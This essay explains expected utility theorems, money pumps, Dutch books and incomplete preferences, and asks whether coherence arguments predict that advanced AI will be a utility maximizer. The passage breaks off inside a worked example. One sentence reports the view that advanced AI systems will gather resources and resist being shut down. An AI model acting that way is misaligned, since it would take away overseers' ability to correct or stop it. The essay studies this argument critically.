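# Do coherence theorems support utility functions when the agent's world is not fixed in advance?

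## What utility theorems say and what they assume about the world

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. An agent, anyone or anything that makes choices, gives each possible result a number, its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every result by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest sum. Frank Ramsey sketched the foundations in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944, and Leonard Savage published a version in 1954 for agents who have to supply their own probabilities.

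Representation theorems prove that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences don't fit any utilities and probabilities will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. The conclusion is that capable agents must at least look like utility maximizers, because a capable agent would avoid such losses.

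The proofs, though, start from a list of outcomes that exists before the agent chooses anything. It is far less clear how much of the argument holds for an agent without such a list, and the answer depends on what the theorems assume.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. At first, the choice depends only on whether the boat is seaworthy.

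| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | Year afloat, no storm damage (200) | Year afloat, storm damage (20) |
| Stay in home town | Life as usual (100) | Life as usual (100) |

The rows are acts, the things the agent can do. The columns are states, ways the world might be that the agent does not control. An act and a state together determine an outcome, a description of how things turn out that is detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about in the choice. The numbers are utilities. If the agent gives the boat a 50% chance of being seaworthy, the year afloat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying at home, so the agent should go. The year afloat can also be described without acts and states, as a lottery, which is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. This lottery gives a 50% chance to each outcome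 in the top row.

An agent prefers X to Y if it finds X more worth choosing, and is indifferent between them if it finds each at least as good as the other. The domain is the set of things the agent's preferences compare, which may be outcomes, lotteries or acts, depending on the theorem. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason, including reasons unrelated to pleasure or money. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. She may be maximizing her utility in this sense.

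### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The numbers in the boat table look arbitrary, and a ranking of outcomes alone would not justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows why with two coin tosses, one between results numbered 2 and 4 and the other between results numbered 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four results in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is now the higher one. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, an agent cannot choose between the tosses by maximizing the average.

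Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices among lotteries to assign utilities that do more than rank outcomes. For example, an agent might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when *p* is 1 and Bangkok when *p* is 0. If the agent is indifferent between them when *p* is 3/4, Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

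That one indifference has consequences. Offer the same agent a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, or else a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam as the alternative. Bangkok is as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff, so half a chance of Bangkok is as good as a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. The agent has to prefer the 40%. An agent who insists on the coin toss has broken one of the axioms, of which there are four:

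- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery with a real chance of both X and Z is better than Y, and some other such lottery is worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a mixture of X with any third lottery Z to a mixture of Y with Z in the same proportion.

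The theorem is an "if and only if". Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M whenever

Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*),

and only then. The sums run over all outcomes *o*, and L(*o*) is the probability that L gives to *o*.

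*Preferences and Utility*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives a proof that in effect repeats the Bangkok exercise for every outcome. The proof starts with the best and worst outcomes. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome in between, there is a gamble between those two that the agent finds equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best in that gamble. Independence then lets the agent replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, and multiplying out the chances leaves a single probability of getting the best outcome. The agent prefers lotteries with a higher such probability, which is the lottery's expected utility.

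Multiplying out the chances requires the further assumption that the agent doesn't care whether a 37.5% chance comes in one stage or two. Some presentations list this as a fifth axiom, while others treat it as part of what a lottery is. The textbook nicknames it "no fun in gambling". If the agent does enjoy gambling, the description of the outcome has to include that enjoyment.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If Amsterdam had been 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. In general, replacing *u* with *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive *a*, changes no choices. Temperature scales work the same way, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. So it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another. Nor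 can we tell from two people's utility functions which of them would enjoy Cardiff more.

### Where Savage gets the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. But a mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold has to judge the probability herself. Even if she has good statistics for the region, she must decide how far they apply to that day. Savage set out to derive both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts.

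We can infer her probabilities from which events she would rather stake a prize on. If she would rather have the prize on condition that it rains than on condition that a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. This only works if the size of the prize doesn't affect where she stakes it, which is one of Savage's axioms. To put a number on her probability of rain, suppose the coin is tossed ten times and she considers all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 600 of them, but would rather bet on 620 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between roughly 0.59 and 0.61. More tosses narrow the range. Once we have her probabilities, we can derive her utilities much as we did for the holidays.

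Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, and he assumes that the agent has preferences over all such functions, however odd. These include constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. He needs constant acts to determine how the agent ranks outcomes independently of the states in which they occur. The agent prefers X to Y if it prefers getting X in every state to getting Y in every state.

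Many of these acts are impossible. One produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Thoma mentions another that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow, and completeness requires her to rank it against everything else. The problem may be smaller than it looks, since Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough to get essentially Savage's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, which treats both acts and outcomes as propositions, doesn't need the impossible acts.

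### Two kinds of axiom

Transitivity looks like a requirement of reason, because someone who violates it seems to be making a mistake. Savage also assumes that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, such as the possible results of a long run of coin tosses. A person who has never considered a run of fifty tosses has not made a mistake. Savage needs the assumption because without it the agent's preferences would not determine a unique probability for each event.

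Axioms like this are structural, meaning that they make the domain rich enough for the proof to work. Savage has another, that the agent is not indifferent among all acts. Ramsey's earlier method requires a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about and considers exactly as likely as not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that nobody can seriously take some of Savage's structural conditions as requirements of rationality. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also makes a structural assumption, that the domain contains every mixture of every pair of lotteries. This is easy to miss because it is in the set-up and not among the four axioms.

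Continuity is a harder case because many people feel that no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death, a preference that would violate the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that people follow continuity in ordinary cases, not that abandoning it would be irrational.

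### Losing by one's own lights

The usual argument for obeying the axioms that do look like requirements of reason is that breaking them can leave an agent worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic choosing among three job contracts who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds A, and the dean offers to replace it with C for $20. He then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and B with A for another $20. She accepts each offer because she prefers the new contract to the one she holds. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

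In the story she doesn't see the later offers coming, and a person who did might turn down the first, so her loss could be due to ignorance rather than her preferences. To rule this out, a money pump is strictly defined as a series of trades that the agent knows about in advance and that still leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that looking ahead does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

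The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells her one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. Both prices are fair by her own estimates, but she has spent $1.20 and will collect only $1 whether or not it rains. If she were instead 40% confident of each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents in total, and she would have to pay out $1.

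An agent can avoid this only if its confidences add up to 100%, and it must obey the other laws of probability to avoid losing on similar bets. The Dutch book argument also needs two philosophical claims, which *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) separates from the theorem about the bets. One is a thesis of Ramsey's that ties degrees of belief to the bets an agent should accept. The other is that it is irrational to have beliefs that mandate a dominated choice, one that does worse than some alternative whatever happens. The argument further assumes that the bettor values each extra dollar equally. It constrains beliefs but, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, not preferences, so it cannot show by itself that an agent has a utility function.

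### The coherence argument in three premises

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they have an expected-utility representation.
2. An agent that violates the axioms is open to avoidable losses.
3. Capable agents avoid such losses.

So the preferences of capable agents have an expected-utility representation.

Of the three premises, only Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, and people who speak of "coherence theorems" tend to blur this. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results usually given that name and notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems do not concern loss or exploitation. Any link between the axioms and losses has to come from money pumps, which work only under assumptions about how the agent plans and trades. Gustafsson thinks money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, but critics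 mainly dispute the argument for completeness.

Money pumps also cannot support the structural axioms, which hold only if the domain is as rich as the proof requires. A bookmaker can profit from someone's cyclic preferences, but hardly from the fact that her world contains no event with a probability of one in a billion. Premise 2 is therefore at best true of the rationality axioms.

The third premise is a claim about what agents are like, and it comes in different strengths. Philosophers usually want to conclude that a rational agent *ought* to satisfy the axioms, while writers on AI safety want to predict that sufficiently advanced machines *will*. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) supports the prediction by arguing that an agent with intransitive preferences pays for each trade around the cycle and ends up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers,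 even if nobody designed them that way. This kind of selection requires someone to make those trades with the agent, and losses big enough to matter.

### What "fixed in advance" means

The theorems take a set of outcomes as given, and none of the three premises specifies where those outcomes come from. Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments also require the agent to recognize when it has returned to where it started. Calling the outcomes fixed in advance involves four assumptions.

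1. *There are complete outcomes, which settle everything the agent cares about.* Someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" won't do as an outcome, because lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If a friend who loves lemonade might drop by, it splits again. Savage wanted outcomes to cover "everything that might happen to the person", as Thoma quotes him, though he knew that people really work with coarser "small worlds". The assumption is that the splitting comes to an end somewhere. There is a price for following it that far, too: the fuller the descriptions, the stranger the constant acts, one of which now has to supply lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

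2. *The agent recognizes when two descriptions name the same outcome.* A shopper who would buy a $40 coat at a quarter off, but not the same coat at $30, fails this test. So do many people in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that *Preferences and Utility* describes. A disease threatens 600 people. Of those who could either save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same certain option read "400 people will die", 22% chose it. A little arithmetic clears that up. In other cases it may take a long proof to find out that two descriptions come to the same thing, and the theorems assume that the agent has already done the work.

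3. *The list of outcomes does not change.* A diner has ranked everything on the menu. If the waiter says that the trout is finished, she has learned which of the possibilities she already had in mind is the true one, and her old ranking tells her what to order instead. If he describes a dish of a kind she had never heard of, her position is different. The dish had no place in her ranking, and no lottery she ever considered had it as a prize. A utility function on the old menu is silent about it, and so are the axioms, which relate preferences only within a given domain.

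4. *What an outcome is worth does not depend on how the agent decides or on what might have happened instead.* Two brothers have one concert ticket. The elder gets it either way, but he may feel quite differently about winning it on a coin toss and about simply taking it. The best-known case of this sort is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, here with the figures of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There are a hundred numbered tickets, and the agent will draw one. The agent can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or else a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. Now change both options so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence forbids the switch, because tickets 35 to 100 never made any difference between the two options. A common defence is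 that getting nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for certain. If that is right, the worth of "nothing" depends on a branch that the agent didn't take.

The money pump also relies on the fourth condition. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, quotes this assumption and objects to it. If the academic remembers that she once held contract A, and refuses any trade that would leave her with something worse than A, she still pays the dean $20 for C. But when he then offers her B, she refuses it even though she prefers it to C, because she likes B less than A.

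## What coherence arguments prove when the outcomes are fixed

When all four conditions hold, the outcomes are fixed in advance, which is the most favorable setting for the coherence argument. Even then, its second premise, that violating the axioms exposes an agent to avoidable losses, is only partly true.

### How the argument reached AI safety

The argument seems to have entered writing about AI with Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro wanted to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, instead of from axioms the reader has to accept. In *The Basic AI Drives* he wrote that a system without a utility function has vulnerabilities that make it "lose resources without benefit". The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*.

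Yudkowsky rests the case on a large family of theorems that start from different ideas of consistency and arrive at the same rule, which is to weight utilities by probabilities and choose the option with the highest sum. He argues that rival theories have no comparable support. So if no utilities and probabilities fit an agent's behaviour, we should expect to find it somewhere paying a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. This is the argument in its strongest form, because a flaw in one proof leaves the others intact. People have concluded from it, for example, that advanced AI systems will gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

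In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems cited as coherence theorems one at a time. He finds none showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it has an expected-utility representation. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems, the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory starts from axioms, not from losses. Cox's theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, derives probabilities from assumptions about degrees of belief and does not concern preferences.

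Some readers thought the title unfair. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that people may call whatever they like a coherence theorem, as long as they don't use the name to imply a result that nobody has proved. He seems right. The theorems are relevant to coherence, but connecting them with losses still takes a further argument.

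### The two results that do mention losses

Of the theorems on Yudkowsky's list, the complete class theorem comes closest to what he needs. It concerns policies, which are plans for what to do after every possible observation. In a simple case without observations, a farmer has to choose a crop before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry, and numbers measure how good each result would be for her.

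| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 2 | 8 |
| Beans | 4 | 3 |

Neither rice nor millet beats beans in both columns. But if the farmer tosses a coin between them, she averages 6 in a wet summer and 4 in a dry one, which is better than beans either way. Beans also never have the highest expected utility, whatever probability she gives to a wet summer. This illustrates the theorem that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance.

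The theorem derives the farmer's probabilities but takes the scores in the table as given. The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores, and draws a line between the points she can reach and the points that would dominate her choice. The slope of that line gives the probabilities. As Thornley points out, an agent without complete and transitive preferences has no such scores, so there are no points to separate. The theorem therefore cannot explain why an agent should have a utility function.

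Dutch books have a similar limit. Some are bets against a person whose confidences don't add up to 100%, and others are bets against a person who changes her mind in the wrong way. The right way is conditionalization, which means that when she learns E, her new confidence in H equals her earlier confidence in H given E.

Suppose a sailor gives a 50% chance to the barometer falling, and an 80% chance to a storm if it does. But if she saw it fall, she would become only 60% confident of a storm. A bookmaker who knows this sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if there is a storm, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall. He also gets her to bet 10 cents at even odds that it will fall. If it falls, she wins the 10 cents but sells the ticket back for 60 cents, which is what she now thinks it is worth. If it doesn't fall, she gets her refund and loses the bet, so she loses 10 cents overall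 in both cases.

The solution is for the sailor to update her beliefs by conditionalizing, which does not change her preferences, even if they are circular. The bookmaker also needs to know in advance what she might observe and how she would respond.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Coherence theorems still need an argument for their axioms, most importantly for completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences has no expected-utility representation.

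Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y without being indifferent, so completeness doesn't follow from the fact that the agent must do something when offered the two. Most of us are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and an eleventh bill in one pot would make us prefer it. Someone offered either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but she may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap, which means that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, and that slightly improving one of them doesn't settle the choice.

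Gustafsson uses much the same test in *Money-Pump Arguments*, with good reason. Relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would not make it easier to exploit, so completeness has practical content only if gaps and indifference lead to different behaviour.

### The egg, the album and a slightly worse egg

A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between A and B and another between A− and B. She holds A and knows that two offers are coming.

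1. She can keep A, which ends the dealing, or swap it for B.
2. If she swapped, she can keep B or swap it for A−.

She has no preference against swapping at either step. If she swaps both times, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

This pump is weaker than the dean's because the egg owner's preferences don't require her to make either swap. An exploiter might end up having only traded an album for an egg. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it would be a poor way to exploit anyone.

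Thornley blocks the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent who has given up A for B therefore keeps B and refuses A−. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so refusing it doesn't go against her preferences.

Under several assumptions, the policy can be proved never to make an agent with foresight act against her own preferences. Suppose that she has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but she prefers B to C. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so if she had looked ahead, she would have taken A and never faced this choice.

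- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can reason backwards, predicting its later choices and allowing for them in its earlier ones.
- It has learned nothing relevant since it turned the option down.

Thornley added the last of these after a reader found a counterexample. In it, someone chooses a lottery ticket over $50, and the ticket wins nothing. If she is then offered $49, the original policy absurdly requires her to refuse, since $49 is worse than the $50 she turned down.

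Another reader objected that the agent also needs a memory, but memory has uses besides blocking money pumps. The assumption that the agent knows in advance what it will be offered is harder to defend. It is part of the strict definition of a money pump, but real agents seldom have this knowledge, and Thornley came to doubt that the assumption suits predictions about advanced AI. Ignorance can also hurt an agent with complete preferences, which may give up A because it expects to be offered something better and then find that only A− and something worse are on offer.

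### Turning caution against the agent

Gustafsson thinks the agent can be forced into a loss. Suppose she swaps A for B and then B for A−. He argues that the second swap wasn't a mistake, because she doesn't prefer B to A−, so the first must have been. Whether a choice was rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the first swap was a mistake even if she would have kept B. He concludes that she should not give up an option for a later choice if that choice might leave her with a worse version of the option and offers nothing she prefers to it.

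A cautious agent avoids the original pump, but Gustafsson then builds another that exploits her caution. Let B− be an album worse than B, and A−− an egg worse than A−. At each of the first three steps, she can take what is offered or continue.

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B−.

At step 4 she might choose either option. Continuing at step 3 therefore risks B− and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so, being cautious, she would take B. Step 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and again she might choose either. Continuing at step 1 therefore risks A−− and can't get her anything she prefers to A−. So she takes A− at step 1, even though she could have had A by refusing every trade.

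Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. By step 4 the agent has turned down B, so she won't take B−, and she gets A. Since she can foresee this, she has no reason to accept A− at the start. Gustafsson has to rely on his assumption that only the options still available matter, so the whole dispute depends on whether that assumption is right. He defends it as a principle of rationality. Predicting what advanced machines will do requires a different claim, that they will ignore the options they gave up. An agent that benefits from remembering those options is an obvious exception.

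The caution itself is also odd. One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* imagined having no preference between apples and bananas. By Gustafsson's reasoning, a banana for certain is better than an apple with a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana instead. That would make sense if the apple and the banana were tied, because a small risk breaks a tie, but small changes do not settle a preferential gap.

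### A choice rule for incomplete preferences

A policy that blocks losses might still miss gains. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it prefers to what it holds. This agent avoids the pump with the egg and the album. But if it holds A and has no preference between A and B, it will refuse to trade A for B, so it can't then trade B for A plus a dollar.

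Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule that handles both cases, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any plan it currently finds acceptable, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier point than another acceptable plan. After the first swap, keeping B and moving to A− both look acceptable, but the rule excludes moving to A− because keeping A was a better plan at the start.

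Petersen assumes only that no chain of "at least as good as" leads back to where it began with a strict preference along the way, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Preferences meet it exactly when their gaps can be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking. He proves that an agent with such preferences who follows the rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For agents who keep choosing the plan that looks best, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The proof doesn't need this assumption for agents who predict their own later choices.

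Something like the representation theorem also still holds. Petersen uses Richard Bradley's result, which represents such agents by a set of pairs of probability and utility functions. Roughly, the agent prefers X to Y when every pair ranks X higher, and has a preference gap when the pairs disagree.

An agent like this still has to respect some constraints under uncertainty, though philosophers disagree about which. Suppose someone tosses a coin, out of your sight, to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of egg and album, and the left one also has a dollar. Yet whichever way the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that you must prefer the left box, against a rival principle that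 permits either. If this is correct, the agent has to consider its overall chances of getting each outcome, much as an expected-utility maximizer would.

### Does the agent end up complete anyway?

Several readers of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that an agent which remembers its refusals and sticks to them will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. They added that decision theory is about behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the agent starts with a ranking or makes one up as it goes along.

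Thornley concedes part of this. An agent that has chosen A over B must from then on treat A as better than B−. But it may still have no preference between A and B, or between A and an improved B. Enough past choices of enough different kinds would remove every such gap in its preferences, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen considers a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it chose a plan arbitrarily and is carrying it out. He also proves that when an agent doesn't know the structure of the choices ahead, its past choices don't close any gaps in its preferences as long as no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far past choices can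 close these gaps.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what one wants to know. For someone who has to deal with the mule, it makes no difference whether the mule has settled on hay or prefers it. But no single utility function would have predicted the mule's choice beforehand, and the coherence argument was supposed to provide one that could.

### The other axioms

The dispute over completeness also affects the arguments for the other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are already complete. Omohundro left out this assumption, and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity.

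Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar for B and another for A, then trades A for C plus a dollar. It now has C again and one dollar less than it started with. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, its preferences don't require the last trade, because it may not prefer C plus a dollar to A.

The agent with the gap does behave strangely. Given a free choice between A and C, it might take either. But suppose that after taking C it could upgrade to B for a penny and then to A for another penny. It foresees that C would lead to A minus two pennies, so it always takes A, even if A costs a penny up front. In effect, it pays a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but the agent has not ended up with anything worse than it could have had. The reader who raised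 the case thought it close enough to a loss to justify keeping transitivity.

Arguments about loss thus support some axioms much better than others, and they support the ban on cycles best. Independence seems reasonable to most people, and there is a money pump against agents that violate it, but such an agent can avoid the loss if it can stick to a plan made in advance. For continuity, even Gustafsson has only an argument that is almost a money pump.

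Completeness may be closer to a structural axiom than to a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists ask only that an agent could complete its preferences without violating the other axioms. Petersen's agents meet that standard even though their preferences remain incomplete.

### Pressure without proof

Defenders of completeness have a more practical reply, that a powerful system that couldn't compare the egg with the album would presumably think about it until it could, since computation takes few resources and important choices justify it. One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that the rock is a bad example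 because we can treat it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete.

Others offered more promising candidates. A system might copy human values, including their gaps, or fall back on a default whenever it meets something unlike its training. Comparing every option with every other might also take too much effort. One reader described flipping a coin whenever the likely results differed too little to justify thinking the decision through.

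Adam Bales argues more generally in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that an agent has reason to get rid of an exploitable preference only if it expects to lose more by keeping it than by changing it. That may not be the case if nobody is around to exploit the preference. An agent that can foresee exploiters may also do better to avoid them than to change its preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg argued in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that representation theorems cannot show that we ought to maximize expected utility. If an agent chooses as though it had certain utilities, it doesn't follow that these are its actual desires or that they should guide it.

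Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a claim weaker than proof, that coherence can make some behaviour more likely. She was answering the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so coherence rules out nothing. She replies that an incoherent agent and its makers both have an incentive to reform it, and that coherent competitors may get ahead of it. These pressures apply when the agent's actual preferences conflict, even if an observer could find some way to make sense of its actions.

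Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. If the program wants its owner to have a good membership and money, rather than this exact sequence of purchases, it has spent an extra dollar a week on classes that the owner can't attend. Both the program and its builder then have a reason to change how it chooses.

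This argument is better than the one from theorems, at least where preferences conflict, but it is less convincing where they are merely missing. Grace also imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She expects coherence to push it towards a single exchange rate, such as twelve. But the creature has a preferential gap, because one blue ball more or less doesn't settle the choice. If it follows Petersen's rule, it takes no sure losses and passes up no sure gains, so coherence gives it no reason to settle on one rate. Some other pressure, such as a preference for simple designs, might still push it towards twelve.

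No one knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, either. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and that we still violate independence in Allais's puzzle. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that coherence in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense may be only one of several patterns that agents settle into. The essay's tentative alternative is an economy, which grows more capable without having a fixed utility function. Someone who cares a lot about a possible flood spends money preparing for it, and then has less influence if the flood never comes. The economy's preferences in dry years therefore depend on how likely the flood was, which violates independence. According to the essay, there is no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, or of how a utility maximizer would keep parts of its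 own processor from taking up new goals.

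## How the choice of outcomes decides what coherence demands

In the trades with the egg and the album, an outcome was whatever the agent held when trading stopped. Nobody argued for that choice, and it is easy to make without noticing, but whether an agent loses anything by trading in a circle depends on it.

### A round trip for $150

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes an agent who pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose she set out with $200, and that an outcome consists of the city she is in and the money she has at a given moment. If one utility function explains all three trips, then she values San Jose with $150 more than San Francisco with $200, Berkeley with $100 more than that, and San Francisco with $50 most of all. So she would rather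 be in San Francisco with $50 than with $200, although she likes money. She is in the same position as the academic with the three contracts, and could have avoided the loss by staying at home.

An outcome can instead be a whole history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. Going round the bay for $150 is one history and staying at home with $200 is another. If the first has a utility of 1 and all others have 0, she makes the same trips and pays the same $150 as before, but every ticket now takes her closer to the best outcome, and she never gives up anything she would rather have kept.

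### Every behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the same trick works for any agent. We can list what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, then assign a utility of 1 to each history in which it does those things throughout and 0 to the rest. The agent then maximizes expected utility, even if the world is partly random, because it is certain to follow its own rule and so get a utility of 1. The same is true of a creature that only twitches, an example Grace discusses. If histories are the outcomes, capable agents will look like utility maximizers, but we can't use this to predict what they will do.

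Shah thinks that people will probably build machines with goals, and that the case for worrying about them needs an assumption about what they care about, which no theorem provides. He didn't infer that advanced machines will be harmless.

The objection does not refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem itself. A person who ranks all lotteries over histories can still violate independence, and we might find this out by asking her about enough hypothetical lotteries. We can't find it out by watching her, because only one history ever happens. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* points out that the theorem is about preferences at a single moment, most of them hypothetical, while the coherence argument is about an agent's observable behaviour over time.

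An obvious response is to define an outcome as the state of the world at one instant. Ngo has three objections to this. The weakest is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He grants that very capable agents probably would keep the same one, since changing it would defeat their current aims.

His second objection is that snapshots exclude reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises have preferences like this too.

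The third and strongest objection is that the traveller never returns to the state she left, because she is now older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, each choice she made was between different snapshots from the earlier ones, so she hasn't contradicted herself even on this reading. Similarly, refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later seems inconsistent only because we ignore the difference between having an ice cream and having one while remembering that you refused it, and no axiom requires an agent to ignore that difference.

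Ngo concludes that agents are coherent or incoherent only relative to the features of the world that people happen to find important. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the broad argument. The third objection doesn't depend much on the details of either definition.

### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome had met the same problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), long before anyone raised it about machines. His example is Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Asked about the circle, he explains that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was a mountain, but not if it was Rome.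 He therefore has four outcomes in mind, and ranks them like this:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
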